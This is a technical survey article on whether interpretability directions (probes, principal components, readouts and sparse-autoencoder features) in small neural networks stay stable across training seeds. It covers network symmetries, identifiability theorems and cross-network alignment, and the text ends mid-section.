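# Stability of Probe and Decoder Directions Across Training Seeds in Small Neural Networks

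## Directions in hidden space and what a random seed changes

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers at every layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, and often report that one direction in the space of these lists tracks something recognisable, such as a person's birth year or the sum of two numbers. Many of these reports are based on a single trained network. The random seed sets the network's initial weights and usually the order of its training data, so changing the seed produces a different network. Replicate networks share an architecture, training data and training procedure, and differ only in their seed. A direction found in one replicate may not appear in the others.

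In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) with 512 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Ten vectors account for nearly all of the matrix that carries the neurons' values to the outputs. They form a pair, u_k and v_k, for each of five "key frequencies", k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For inputs a and b, the sum of the 512 neuron values weighted by the entries of u_14 is close to 44.1·cos(2π·14(a+b)/113), and this single term explains 93.2% of that sum's variance. Deleting all five key frequencies reduces the network's performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improves it.

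Most networks that have learned modular addition would not contain u_14. Of the 151 networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), most had three to five key frequencies, and across networks these were spread roughly uniformly over all possible values. A modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies, so under a uniform draw a replicate with five of them would include k = 14 about one time in eleven. The seed in that experiment also changed which sums the network trained on, so initial weights alone may not explain the spread. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found the same pattern in a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition. Their networks consistently learned one kind of algorithm, but the frequencies, or analogues of frequencies, that a network used varied from seed to seed. They call this weak universality. Their results count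 against strong universality, in which all similarly trained networks learn the same features.

### Activations, directions and scores

For an input x, let h(x) be a layer's activation, the vector of values of its d units. A direction v is a vector of length one in the same d-dimensional space, and the score of x on v is the dot product v·h(x). Rescaling u_14 to length one makes it a direction and changes only the scale of the score. Two directions in the same space agree to the extent that their cosine is near 1 (or near −1, where the sign is arbitrary). For unit vectors, the cosine is the dot product. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's representation at a layer as the N × d matrix whose rows are the activations of N inputs.

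Several methods can produce a direction, and they give different results on the same layer. For example, a layer with two units might receive four inputs. The two inputs with a positive label have activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the two with a negative label have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The four activations average to zero.

The first principal component (PC) is the direction along which the activations vary most, the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. Here that matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and the first PC is about (0.75, 0.66), which accounts for 95% of the variance. The calculation uses no labels, and a high-variance direction is not necessarily a relevant one. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, computed the PCs of an image classifier layer by layer and found that in the earlier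 layers a linear classifier kept improving as they added low-variance components.

The class-mean difference is the mean activation on positive examples minus the mean activation on negative examples, scaled to length one, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). The two means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the direction is (1, 0).

A probe is a linear model fitted after training to predict a chosen variable from the activations, and its weight vector is the probe direction. With labels of +1 and −1, least squares gives the weights (1, −1), which predict all four labels exactly. This direction is 45° from the class-mean difference and nearly perpendicular to the first PC. The second unit carries no information about the label on its own, since it takes the values 2 and −2 in both classes. The probe still gives it weight because it shares a disturbance with the first unit, and subtracting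 it cancels the disturbance. Probe weights in general both pick up signal and cancel noise, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give this as their reason for building directions from class means instead. Multiplying the probe weights by the covariance matrix undoes the cancelling. The product, called the activation pattern, shows how activations vary with the probe's output. Here it is (1, 0), which is the direction of the class-mean difference. The two always match up to scale for an unpenalised least-squares probe on two classes.

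A readout direction is a weight vector in the network's output layer, trained together with the layers below it. Training could have produced the weights (3, −2), which give the four inputs scores of 5, 1, −1 and −5 and so classify them all correctly. The activations alone don't determine whether the weights will be (3, −2) or (1, −1). The vectors u_k of the modular-addition network are readout directions because Nanda and colleagues built them from the network's map from neurons to outputs.

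The last kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of non-negative feature values, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where the function σ sets many of them to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec, where W_dec z is a sum of the decoder matrix's columns weighted by the feature values. Training minimizes reconstruction error while a penalty or a fixed cap keeps nearly all feature values at zero, so each input uses only a few columns. Each column, scaled to length one, is a dictionary direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) fits 16,384 columns to one layer of the language model GPT-2, with 64 active at a time. In the two-unit example, an autoencoder limited to one active feature per input could reconstruct the data perfectly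 with four columns pointing at the four activations, the first of them (0.83, 0.55). With two active features, it could also do so with (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and their negatives.

| Direction | In the example | Uses labels | Learned with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | (0.75, 0.66) | No | No |
| Class-mean difference | (1, 0) | Yes | No |
| Probe direction | (0.71, −0.71) | Yes | No |
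| Activation pattern | (1, 0) | Yes | No |
| Readout direction | (0.83, −0.55) | Yes, the training labels | Yes |
| Dictionary direction | (0.83, 0.55), among others | No | No |

The term "decoder direction" covers both readout directions, which are learned during the network's training, and dictionary directions, which are fitted separately afterwards. Using one term for both is convenient but a little risky, because readers may miss this difference.

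The principal components (PCs) of a given network on given inputs are fixed, up to sign and ties in variance. But they can change with the training seed, because the activations depend on the network's weights and the weights depend on the seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The networks differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band. After further training on a new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Training two poor networks to copy a good one's hidden activations raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, while copying its outputs had no effect. So networks with nearly equal losses had hidden geometries that differed in ways that affected generalization,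 and one cannot assume that their PCs match.

### Which randomness

"We retrained with another seed" can refer to several random draws, and varying each one answers a different question.

- Initial weights, with the data order fixed: does the direction depend on where training started?
- Data order, with the initial weights fixed: does it depend on the sequence of examples?
- The sample of data behind a probe or autoencoder, with the network fixed: does the direction belong to the network, or to the examples somebody happened to collect?
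- The initialisation of the probe or autoencoder, with network and sample fixed: does the fitting procedure have one answer at all?

The model seed usually controls both the initial weights and the data order. A refit is a new fit of the probe or decoder on the same network, with another seed or another sample. Refits don't measure the effect of retraining, but without them low agreement between two networks is hard to interpret, because the fit may be unstable even on a single network.

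*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) uses the standard design for separating the effects of initial weights and data order, which is to train a network for every combination of several weight seeds and several order seeds. The weight seeds there set only the final classification layer. The two sources produced similar variation in performance, each only slightly less than the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern with only five language models per condition. The standard deviation of loss across runs was 0.0076 when only initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent sources would have given about 0.0105 together, so the two effects overlap.

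Initialisation and data order may also interact. Yang and Park crossed the initial weights of ten runs with their data orders, and a run's original score predicted neither how well its initial weights did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other initial weights. None of these experiments scored directions, but if directions behave the same way, the question of whether a direction in a particular network came from the initialisation or the data order may have no answer.

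Some of the randomness in training doesn't come from the seed. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates algorithmic sources of randomness, such as random initialisation and shuffling, from implementation sources in hardware and low-level software. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured the implementation kind by retraining an image generator 24 times with every seed held fixed. Floating-point differences between runs typically left the weights 5–6% of their norm apart, but a standard score of image quality barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.047 compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. This is only partly reassuring for work on directions, because the hidden space can change while an output score stays the same. A same-seed rerun takes little effort and is worth including as a control.

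The description of a published set of replicates can also be wrong about what varies, so it is worth checking. PolyPythias is a public suite of language models trained with separate seeds for initial weights and data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the 160-million-parameter models and found that those released as differing from the original Pythia-160M only in initial weights had the same initial weights and data order as the original. Even so, by the end of training their weights were about as far from the original's as those of the models trained with a different data order.

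*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits a probe with 2,049 parameters to only 64 training examples. Many hyperplanes separate 64 points in a space that large, so the probe can classify well even though its direction depends mostly on which examples were sampled. To test for this, the paper resamples the training pairs 200 times, refits the probe each time and counts the direction as stable only if its mean cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. The probe's initialisation matters less. A least-squares problem with more examples than dimensions normally has a single solution, wherever the optimiser starts. Sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 of them on the same GPT-2 activations to see which decoder columns recurred across runs.

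### Four grades of "canonical"

Suppose two replicate networks do seem to have the same direction. That claim can hold at four strengths.

In the strictest sense, a direction is stable if it is the same vector in shared coordinates, with a cosine near 1 and no adjustment. This is the natural standard for refits, because two probes on one network share a coordinate system. It rarely makes sense between replicate networks. Hidden units are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another, and reordering units is only one of the symmetries that let equally good networks differ.

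A direction can instead be the same vector after alignment. An alignment is a map, fitted on shared inputs, that carries one network's activations into the other's coordinates. Strictly speaking, a canonical direction reaches at least this grade. Removing arbitrary coordinates can completely change which networks look similar. In *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), hundreds of small classifiers trained on successive windows of drifting data clustered by seed when plotted by their raw weights. Once the hidden units were in a common order, the classifiers clustered by time window, although the two plotted components held only about 10% of the variance. This comparison used weights, but the same point applies to activations.

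Two networks may also share a subspace without sharing the vectors within it. If activations vary equally along two perpendicular directions, any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane serves equally well as principal components, and small random differences decide which pair PCA returns. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported that sets of units spanned low-dimensional subspaces common to several networks, while the particular basis vectors differed. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar between autoencoders trained on one network, where decoder columns that failed to reappear individually still spanned a reproducible subspace. A shared subspace is informative only if it is small, because two subspaces that each fill most of the space will overlap whatever the networks have learned.

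Finally, the networks may agree only in input-output behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues note that functionally similar models may use dissimilar representations, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies how much of that geometry the function leaves undetermined. The direction u_14 has only this grade of agreement with any replicate that lacks frequency 14, because the replicate has nothing for it to match. Six retrainings of the modular-addition transformer in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) selected varying frequencies, and two that share a frequency k need not have learned the same object. Finding frequency 14 in a replicate is therefore not enough to give u_14 a higher grade.

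The grades apply to directions, not algorithms, so u_14 could get a low grade even if every network adds using cosines. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports a similar case, though it compares architectures as well as runs. The geometry of the hidden states varied a good deal, but the arrangement of the fixed points, the states where the dynamics come to rest, varied far less.

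### Why small networks

Most of this work uses small networks, partly because estimating how often a direction recurs takes at least dozens of training runs, and few groups could afford that many with a large language model. Chughtai and colleagues trained one of their networks with 50 seeds, and Yang and Park trained theirs with 278.

The other reason is that the true values a probe should recover are sometimes known. Yang and Park know the true coordinates of every city. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) probed a four-layer transformer of width 64 trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The ideal predictor for such a process must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and Bayes' rule gives those probabilities exactly. The study also covered every sequence of up to eight symbols, so its main probes had no sampling error.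 In this setup, if a direction moves between seeds, neither noisy labels nor an unlucky sample of inputs can be the cause.

However, small tasks can exaggerate how much directions depend on the seed. Modular addition has 56 frequencies that are about equally useful, so the seed largely determines which ones a network learns. Natural data may favour some features much more strongly, and directions for those features could recur across seeds more often than u_14 does.

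## Why equally good networks can hold different directions

Two modular-addition networks with different key frequencies carry out the task through different internal steps, so we would expect their directions to differ. But directions can differ even between networks that compute exactly the same function. This can happen in a linear network with one hidden layer, which computes y = W₂W₁x. Here W₁ turns the input x into the hidden activation h = W₁x, and each row of W₂, scaled to length one, is a readout direction.

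Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix with one row per hidden unit, gives a network that computes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. The new network therefore has the same output on every input and the same training loss, but its hidden activations are h′ = Qh instead of h.

### How each direction changes with Q

The difference between two activations, a − b, becomes Q(a − b). Averaging doesn't affect this, so a class-mean difference v becomes Qv.

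A readout has to undo Q to keep the output the same. Let w be the weights for one output, which equals w·h. In the new network the weights are w′ = Q⁻ᵀw, where Q⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of Q, and the output is still w′·h′ = wᵀQ⁻¹Qh = w·h.

Unregularised probes also follow the readout rule. Least squares gives the weights w = C⁻¹c, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is the covariance of the activations with the target. In the new network these become C′ = QCQᵀ and c′ = Qc, so the probe weights become Q⁻ᵀC⁻¹Q⁻¹Qc = Q⁻ᵀw. Multiplying these weights by the new covariance matrix gives the new activation pattern, QCQᵀQ⁻ᵀw = QCw, which is Q times the old pattern. Patterns therefore follow the same rule as mean differences.

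Principal components follow neither rule in general. If v is an eigenvector of C, then Qv is an eigenvector of QCQᵀ whenever Q is a rotation or reflection, because QᵀQ is then the identity and QCQᵀQv = QCv. Multiplying all activations by one constant doesn't change the components' directions either. Any other Q stretches some directions more than others, which can change where the variance is greatest. Ridge probes have a similar problem because their penalty depends on the length of the weight vector, which only rotations and reflections preserve. Dictionary directions do too, because reconstruction error is a squared distance.

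| Direction | Becomes | For which Q |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference, activation pattern | Qv | Any invertible Q |
| Readout, unregularised probe | Q⁻ᵀw | Any invertible Q |
| Principal component, dictionary direction | Qv | Rotations and reflections |
| Ridge probe | Qw | Rotations and reflections |

For a rotation or reflection, Q⁻ᵀ equals Q, so all the rules coincide. Other matrices still preserve the dot product of a readout with a mean difference, since (Q⁻ᵀw)·(Qv) = w·v. The distance by which a readout separates two classes therefore depends only on the function the network computes. The angle between the readout and the mean difference can vary among networks that compute the same function, because Q can change the lengths of both vectors.

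### Two examples in the plane

Suppose two hidden units vary independently with variances 4 and 1, and the network outputs the value of the second unit. The readout is (0, 1), and the first PC is (1, 0), which accounts for 80% of the variance. Now let Q halve the first unit and double the second. The variances become 1 and 4, so the first PC turns 90° to (0, 1). The readout weights become (0, 0.5), so their direction is unchanged. A researcher using PCA would conclude that the main direction has nothing to do with the task in the first network but is the task variable itself in the second.

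In the second example, by contrast, the readout turns much more than the first PC. The units have variances 100 and 1, and the output is the first unit, so the readout and the first PC are both (1, 0). Let the new activations be h′ = (h₁ + h₂, h₂). Their covariance matrix has rows (101, 1) and (1, 1), and its top eigenvector is only about 0.6° from (1, 0). But to recover h₁, the readout must now subtract the second unit from the first, so its weights become (1, −1), which is 45° from (1, 0). The activation pattern stays at (1, 0).

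Rotating one network's activations to match the other's, as Procrustes alignment does, would not align the directions in either example. In the first, the best-fitting rotation is no rotation, so the PCs stay 90° apart. In the second, it is about 0.6°, which leaves the readouts about 44° apart. An unrestricted linear map could recover Q and align the directions in both examples.

Stretching the units unequally can move PCs a long way, and mixing a weak unit into a strong one can do the same to readouts, so neither kind of direction is inherently canonical. Which is more stable depends on the matrices Q that relate the trained networks.

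### Which solutions fix the hidden geometry

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the solution manifold of a two-layer linear network, which is the set of all weight settings that minimize squared error. They assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, in which case every local minimum is also a global one.

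Solutions on this manifold can differ in more than the choice of Q. Some input directions matter to the task, some vary in the data but are irrelevant to the task, and some never occur in the training data. W₁ can carry irrelevant directions into the hidden layer as long as W₂ keeps them out of the output. How W₁ maps directions that never occur has no effect on the training loss. Braun and colleagues separate four classes of solution by what the weights minimize in addition to the training loss. In the table below, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

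| Class | What it minimizes besides training error | Hidden geometry on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Fixed up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed up to rotation and reflection |

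The least-squares condition can't constrain Q because it applies only to the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change. Constraining Q takes a condition on the separate factors, such as minimizing the sum of squared weights. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can compute y = 6x with weights of 1 and 6, whose squares sum to 37, or 2 and 3, whose squares sum to 13. The smallest possible sum is 12, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6, so only their shared sign is free. For matrices, if USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to outputs, every minimum weight-norm solution has W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors, so R cancels in the product. The data determine U, S and V, so solutions can differ only in R.

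In one demonstration, the network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of categories (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable). The inputs are random vectors, and the 31 outputs mark the items' places in the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found a general linear solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant when displayed as an image. The dot-product similarities between these activations are unrelated to the hierarchy. In a minimum representation-norm solution, items closer in the hierarchy have more similar activations, whatever R is. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. The two minimum-norm classes therefore determine different geometries unless the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated with equal variance.

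Two networks from the same minimum-norm class therefore have matching PCs after a rotation, except where PCs tie in variance. The PCs of networks from the first two classes don't necessarily match this way. The formulas imply that if the activations of a minimum representation-norm solution average to zero, its PCs are also the main axes of W₂. This makes such solutions the simplest case of an aligned network, one whose readout axes and PCs agree.

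Braun and colleagues also ran random walks along the solution manifold. For general and least-squares solutions, each step added a little noise to both weight matrices and then used gradient descent to return to the manifold, with an extra correction for the least-squares class. For the minimum-norm classes, each step changed R at random. The networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and the walks lasted 100 steps. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the first step quickly became inaccurate, although the network's outputs on the training data stayed the same. On the minimum-norm manifolds, the decoder fails only because the hidden coordinates rotate, so rotating it along with R would restore its accuracy.

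The walks also show that comparing hidden layers can mislead. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the fit depended mainly on which class of solution each network had, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions were the best predictors because their hidden layers also carry irrelevant input directions, which give the regression more to predict from. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

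### What could push training towards a fixed geometry

Good generalization does not force networks into one of the minimum-norm classes. The error on new inputs depends only on the outputs, and therefore on the product W₂W₁, which Q does not change. Noise in the inputs does not force networks into these classes either. Noise with variance σ² raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the size of W₂W₁, which favours least-squares solutions, and their hidden geometry is almost arbitrary.

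If the two weight matrices have random errors E₁ and E₂, the network computes (W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x. The errors add E₂h, W₂E₁x and E₂E₁x to the correct output, where h = W₁x is the vector of hidden activations. The average squared size of the first term increases with the size of h, and that of the second increases with the size of W₂. The third term doesn't depend on the weights. If the noise variances are suitably scaled, the expected loss is lowest when the hidden activations and W₂ together are as small as possible, which defines a minimum representation-norm solution.

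The planar examples fit this. Mixing the second unit into the first raised the total variance from 101 to 102 and doubled the squared length of the readout, so the altered network is more sensitive to weight noise. In the stretching example, both networks have a unit that does not affect the output. A network with minimum representation norm would keep that unit at zero, so its first PC and readout would point in the same direction.

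These results describe the minima regardless of the training algorithm, so they don't establish which minimum a given algorithm reaches. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, directly favours the minimum weight-norm class. Braun and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a similar bias without any explicit penalty. There is therefore some reason to expect replicates of small networks trained with weight decay to agree better than the full solution manifold alone would suggest.

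Further simulations used nonlinear networks, for which nobody has a complete description of the manifold. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z, and learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Starting from a trained network, an optimiser reshaped the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted label of every training image the same. This constraint is looser than in the linear case because the predicted probabilities can change.

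A second set of simulations preserved the function more strictly. Beginning with networks trained from eight initialisations, Braun and colleagues changed each in four ways:

- They multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and divided its outgoing weights by the same constant.
- They added units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- They copied units and halved the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy.
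- They changed the first-layer weights along input directions that never occur in the training images.

None of these changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. With noisy inputs, only the last change raised it. With noisy weights, the first three did, though copying raised it less because the errors of the two copies partly average out. This division matches the linear theory. Because the researchers constructed these networks from trained ones, the simulations show which differences the task permits but are weaker evidence of how often a new seed would produce them.

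### Symmetries of ReLU layers and transformers

A nonlinear activation function rules out most choices of Q. If h = σ(z), where σ acts on each unit separately, a change of coordinates A before σ must be equivalent to some change of coordinates B after it, so that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) calls the set of invertible matrices A that have such a B the intertwiner group of σ. For these matrices, the earlier layer's weights can absorb A, and the next layer's weights can undo B.

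For ReLU, Klabunde and colleagues give the symmetry group as every product of a permutation and a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Permutations only renumber the units, and positive scaling can be applied before or after ReLU with the same result, as in max(0, 3z) = 3·max(0, z). A rotation that mixes two units generally isn't in the group, because clipping a mixture at zero differs from mixing two clipped values. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that the symmetries of two other common activation functions, GELU and sigmoid, also decompose into a permutation and a diagonal matrix. For GELU, only the permutations remain, because doubling its input doesn't multiply its output by a constant.

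The first planar example, Q = diag(0.5, 2), is an exact ReLU symmetry, so rescaling units can rotate the first PC of a ReLU layer by 90° without changing the network's function. Weight decay mostly removes this freedom, because for each active unit only one scale minimizes the sum of squared incoming and outgoing weights. The second example mixes units and isn't an exact ReLU symmetry.

Copied units can also move PCs. Suppose a layer has two independent units with variances 4 and 3 and a third that is always zero. The first PC lies along the first unit. If the third unit becomes a copy of the second, and the second's outgoing weights are split equally between them, the network's width and function stay the same. But the variance along the direction the two copies share is 6, so the first PC turns 90° to lie along that direction.

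Transformers have a different set of symmetries in their residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. No activation function acts on this vector directly, so without normalisation, any invertible matrix Q could transform it without changing the network's output. The embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream would be multiplied by Q, and every matrix that reads from it would compensate with Q⁻¹. But most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotations and reflections preserve but unequal stretching doesn't. Any learned scale factors for separate coordinates can first be moved into the reading matrices, so they don't restrict Q further. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so Q must also map (1, 1, …, 1) to a multiple of itself.

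With normalisation, the exact symmetries of the residual stream transform the PCs in the same way as the activations, but stretching in a ReLU layer does not. Training may still produce some rotations more often than others, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately and so behaves differently when the coordinates are rotated.

Exact symmetries don't explain all the differences between replicates. Braun and colleagues note that the known ReLU invariances fully describe the global minima when one network learns to copy another, but might miss some equivalent networks elsewhere. No permutation or rescaling of neurons turns a modular-addition network with key frequency 14 into one without that frequency.

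### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Identifiability theorems establish what equally good networks must have in common, despite the symmetries that allow them to differ. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved such a theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) for a family of models that includes ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. In these models, the probability of label y given input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden activation and g(y) is the readout vector for y.

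Suppose two networks, f and f′, assign the same probabilities to every input. Dividing the probability of label a by that of label b cancels the normalising constant, and taking logarithms leaves

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

If the last hidden layer has M units, we can choose M pairs of labels and use the differences between their readout vectors as the columns of two matrices, L for the network f and L′ for the network f′. The equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (LL′⁻¹)ᵀ, and A is the same for every x. The differences between readout vectors transform by A⁻ᵀ, which agrees with the rule for readouts above.

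The matrices can be invertible only if there are enough labels. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and with K classes and M hidden dimensions it requires K ≥ M + 1. GPT-2 has enough labels, with tens of thousands of possible next tokens and at least 768 hidden dimensions, but many small networks do not. The modular-addition network has 113 possible answers and 512 neurons, and the MNIST networks above have 10 classes and 1,024 hidden units. In these networks, equal probabilities fix at most K − 1 dimensions of the hidden layer, and the rest can differ freely.

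Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that an invertible linear map A relates the two networks' representations. Both planar examples use such a map, but the first PC turned by 90° in one and the readout turned by 45° in the other. Individual directions in linearly identifiable networks can therefore agree very poorly until someone finds A and uses it to align them.

Equal probabilities are also a strong assumption, and nearly equal ones are not enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart their probabilities are, is tiny. For example, one network might give three labels scores of 20, 0 and −5 before normalisation, while another gives them 20, −5 and 0. Both are almost certain of the first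 label, and the divergence is about 0.00000001. But the log-ratio of the second label to the third is 5 in one network and −5 in the other, and the theorem relies on log-ratios to relate the hidden layers. The same may be true of modular-addition networks, since networks with different key frequencies can all be nearly certain of the right answer and still rank the wrong answers differently.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely networks match the theorem's prediction after finite training. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear maps that make two sets of activations as correlated as possible. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional hidden layer, built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the mean correlation rose to nearly its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In self-supervised networks trained on small photographs, linear similarity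 increased with more data and with wider hidden layers, from 64 to 8,192 units. Across four versions of GPT-2, the last hidden layer was much more correlated than three earlier layers, as the theory predicts. However, the four versions differ in size, so they aren't replicates.

Other theorems compare a network's representation with the true variables behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier can recover these variables up to a linear map. The proof assumes that the variables lie on a sphere and cluster around one vector per class, that there are many class vectors and they are well spread out, and that different values of the variables always produce different inputs. Under these conditions, every replicate would contain a probe direction for each true variable, but the direction's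 coordinates would vary between networks. In a related result for classifiers that treat each training example as its own class, forcing the readout vectors to length one reduces the linear map to a rotation with a common scale factor, so this small design choice can determine whether PCs are comparable between networks.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, keep these two kinds of guarantee apart. Statistical identifiability means that replicates agree with one another, and structural identifiability means that they agree with the truth. Their main theorem concerns the first kind and extends to layers followed by a nonlinear part of the network, which they call the decoder (unrelated to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder). Suppose that two optimally trained networks have identical outputs, and that each decoder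 stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then a rigid map, made of rotations, reflections and shifts, carries one network's activations to within ε of the other's, where

ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the set of activations, and c depends only on their dimension. In outline, mapping one hidden layer to the shared outputs and then back to the other hidden layer changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², and a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid one. The proof also assumes that the decoder is smooth and gives different activations different outputs, and that the activations fill a convex region.

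These conditions are hard to meet. A classifier that discards part of its hidden activation violates the second condition, as does the network in the stretching example, whose output ignores one unit. The bound is also loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so ε exceeds the diameter once L is greater than about 0.0014. The theorem is more useful for explaining why gentle decoders favour rigid agreement than for giving a numerical guarantee.

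Nelson and colleagues also seem to leave a gap when they apply the theorem to earlier layers of language models. They take the last hidden layer as the shared output, but Roeder and colleagues' theorem fixes that layer only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances. If the "earlier" layer is the last hidden layer, the decoder does nothing, L is 0, and the argument would imply that the linear map is an exact rotation, but the planar examples show that it need not be. Autoencoders trained on squared error avoid this problem because their optimal outputs are unique.

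Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem on pairs of autoencoders with two-dimensional hidden layers, trained on MNIST from different seeds. They varied how much the decoder could distort distances. The less it distorted them, the smaller the error left after the best rigid map, even when reconstruction was poor.

They then whiten the activations, which gives every direction equal variance and reduces a linear ambiguity to a rotation, and use independent component analysis (ICA) to remove that rotation. ICA searches for the axes along which the whitened activations are least like a normal distribution. If those axes are well defined, two networks related by a linear map have the same axes except for their order and signs. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a small initial mismatch stays small. In the second planar example, ICA could recover h₁ and h₂ from both networks, provided that the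 two variables aren't normally distributed. If they are, every rotation of the whitened data has the same distribution, so ICA can't identify the axes. Whitening also discards the variances, so the resulting axes are no longer PCs.

In trained networks this works only in part. Nelson and colleagues compared two language models with the Pythia-160M architecture, measuring the mean error in the last hidden layer as a fraction of the diameter. Matching coordinates by signed permutation alone gave an error of 0.219. The best rigid map with a common scale factor lowered it to 0.150, and the best linear map to 0.131. ICA, which doesn't use the pairing of activations to find its axes, lowered it to 0.202, or 25% of the rigid map's improvement. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the errors were 0.382 with signed permutation, 0.206 with the rigid map, 0.175 with the linear map and 0.312 with ICA.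 ICA did best on masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, achieving nearly 60% of the rigid map's improvement in one pair.

A rotation therefore removes much of the mismatch that a linear map can remove, but in these two pairs a good deal remains even after the linear map. Nelson and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, which makes the more flexible maps look more accurate than they are, so the remaining mismatch is probably larger on new inputs.

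## Putting replicate networks into common coordinates

Suppose two replicates each have a probe for the same variable, and the cosine between the probe directions is 0.03. This doesn't show that the networks represent the variable differently, because each direction is expressed in its own network's coordinates.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain why these coordinates vary randomly between training runs. If the distribution of initial weights is the same in every direction, as with independent normal draws, applying a fixed rotation to the activations doesn't change the distribution of training runs. A trained network and a rotated copy of it are therefore equally likely outcomes. So even when a rotation would make two independently trained networks identical, the raw cosine between their directions averages zero,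 with a standard deviation of 1/√d in a layer with d dimensions (0.125 for d = 64 and 0.044 for d = 512). The Adam optimiser favours some axes over others, but the seed still determines which axis each feature ends up on.

A high raw cosine can be just as uninformative. Activations in a ReLU layer are never negative, so the cosine between the mean activations of any two networks is never negative either. Even unrelated vectors whose entries are the absolute values of independent normal draws have an average cosine of about 0.64.

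### When the coordinates are already shared

Refits on one network need no alignment, and aligning them could even hide the instability that they are supposed to measure.

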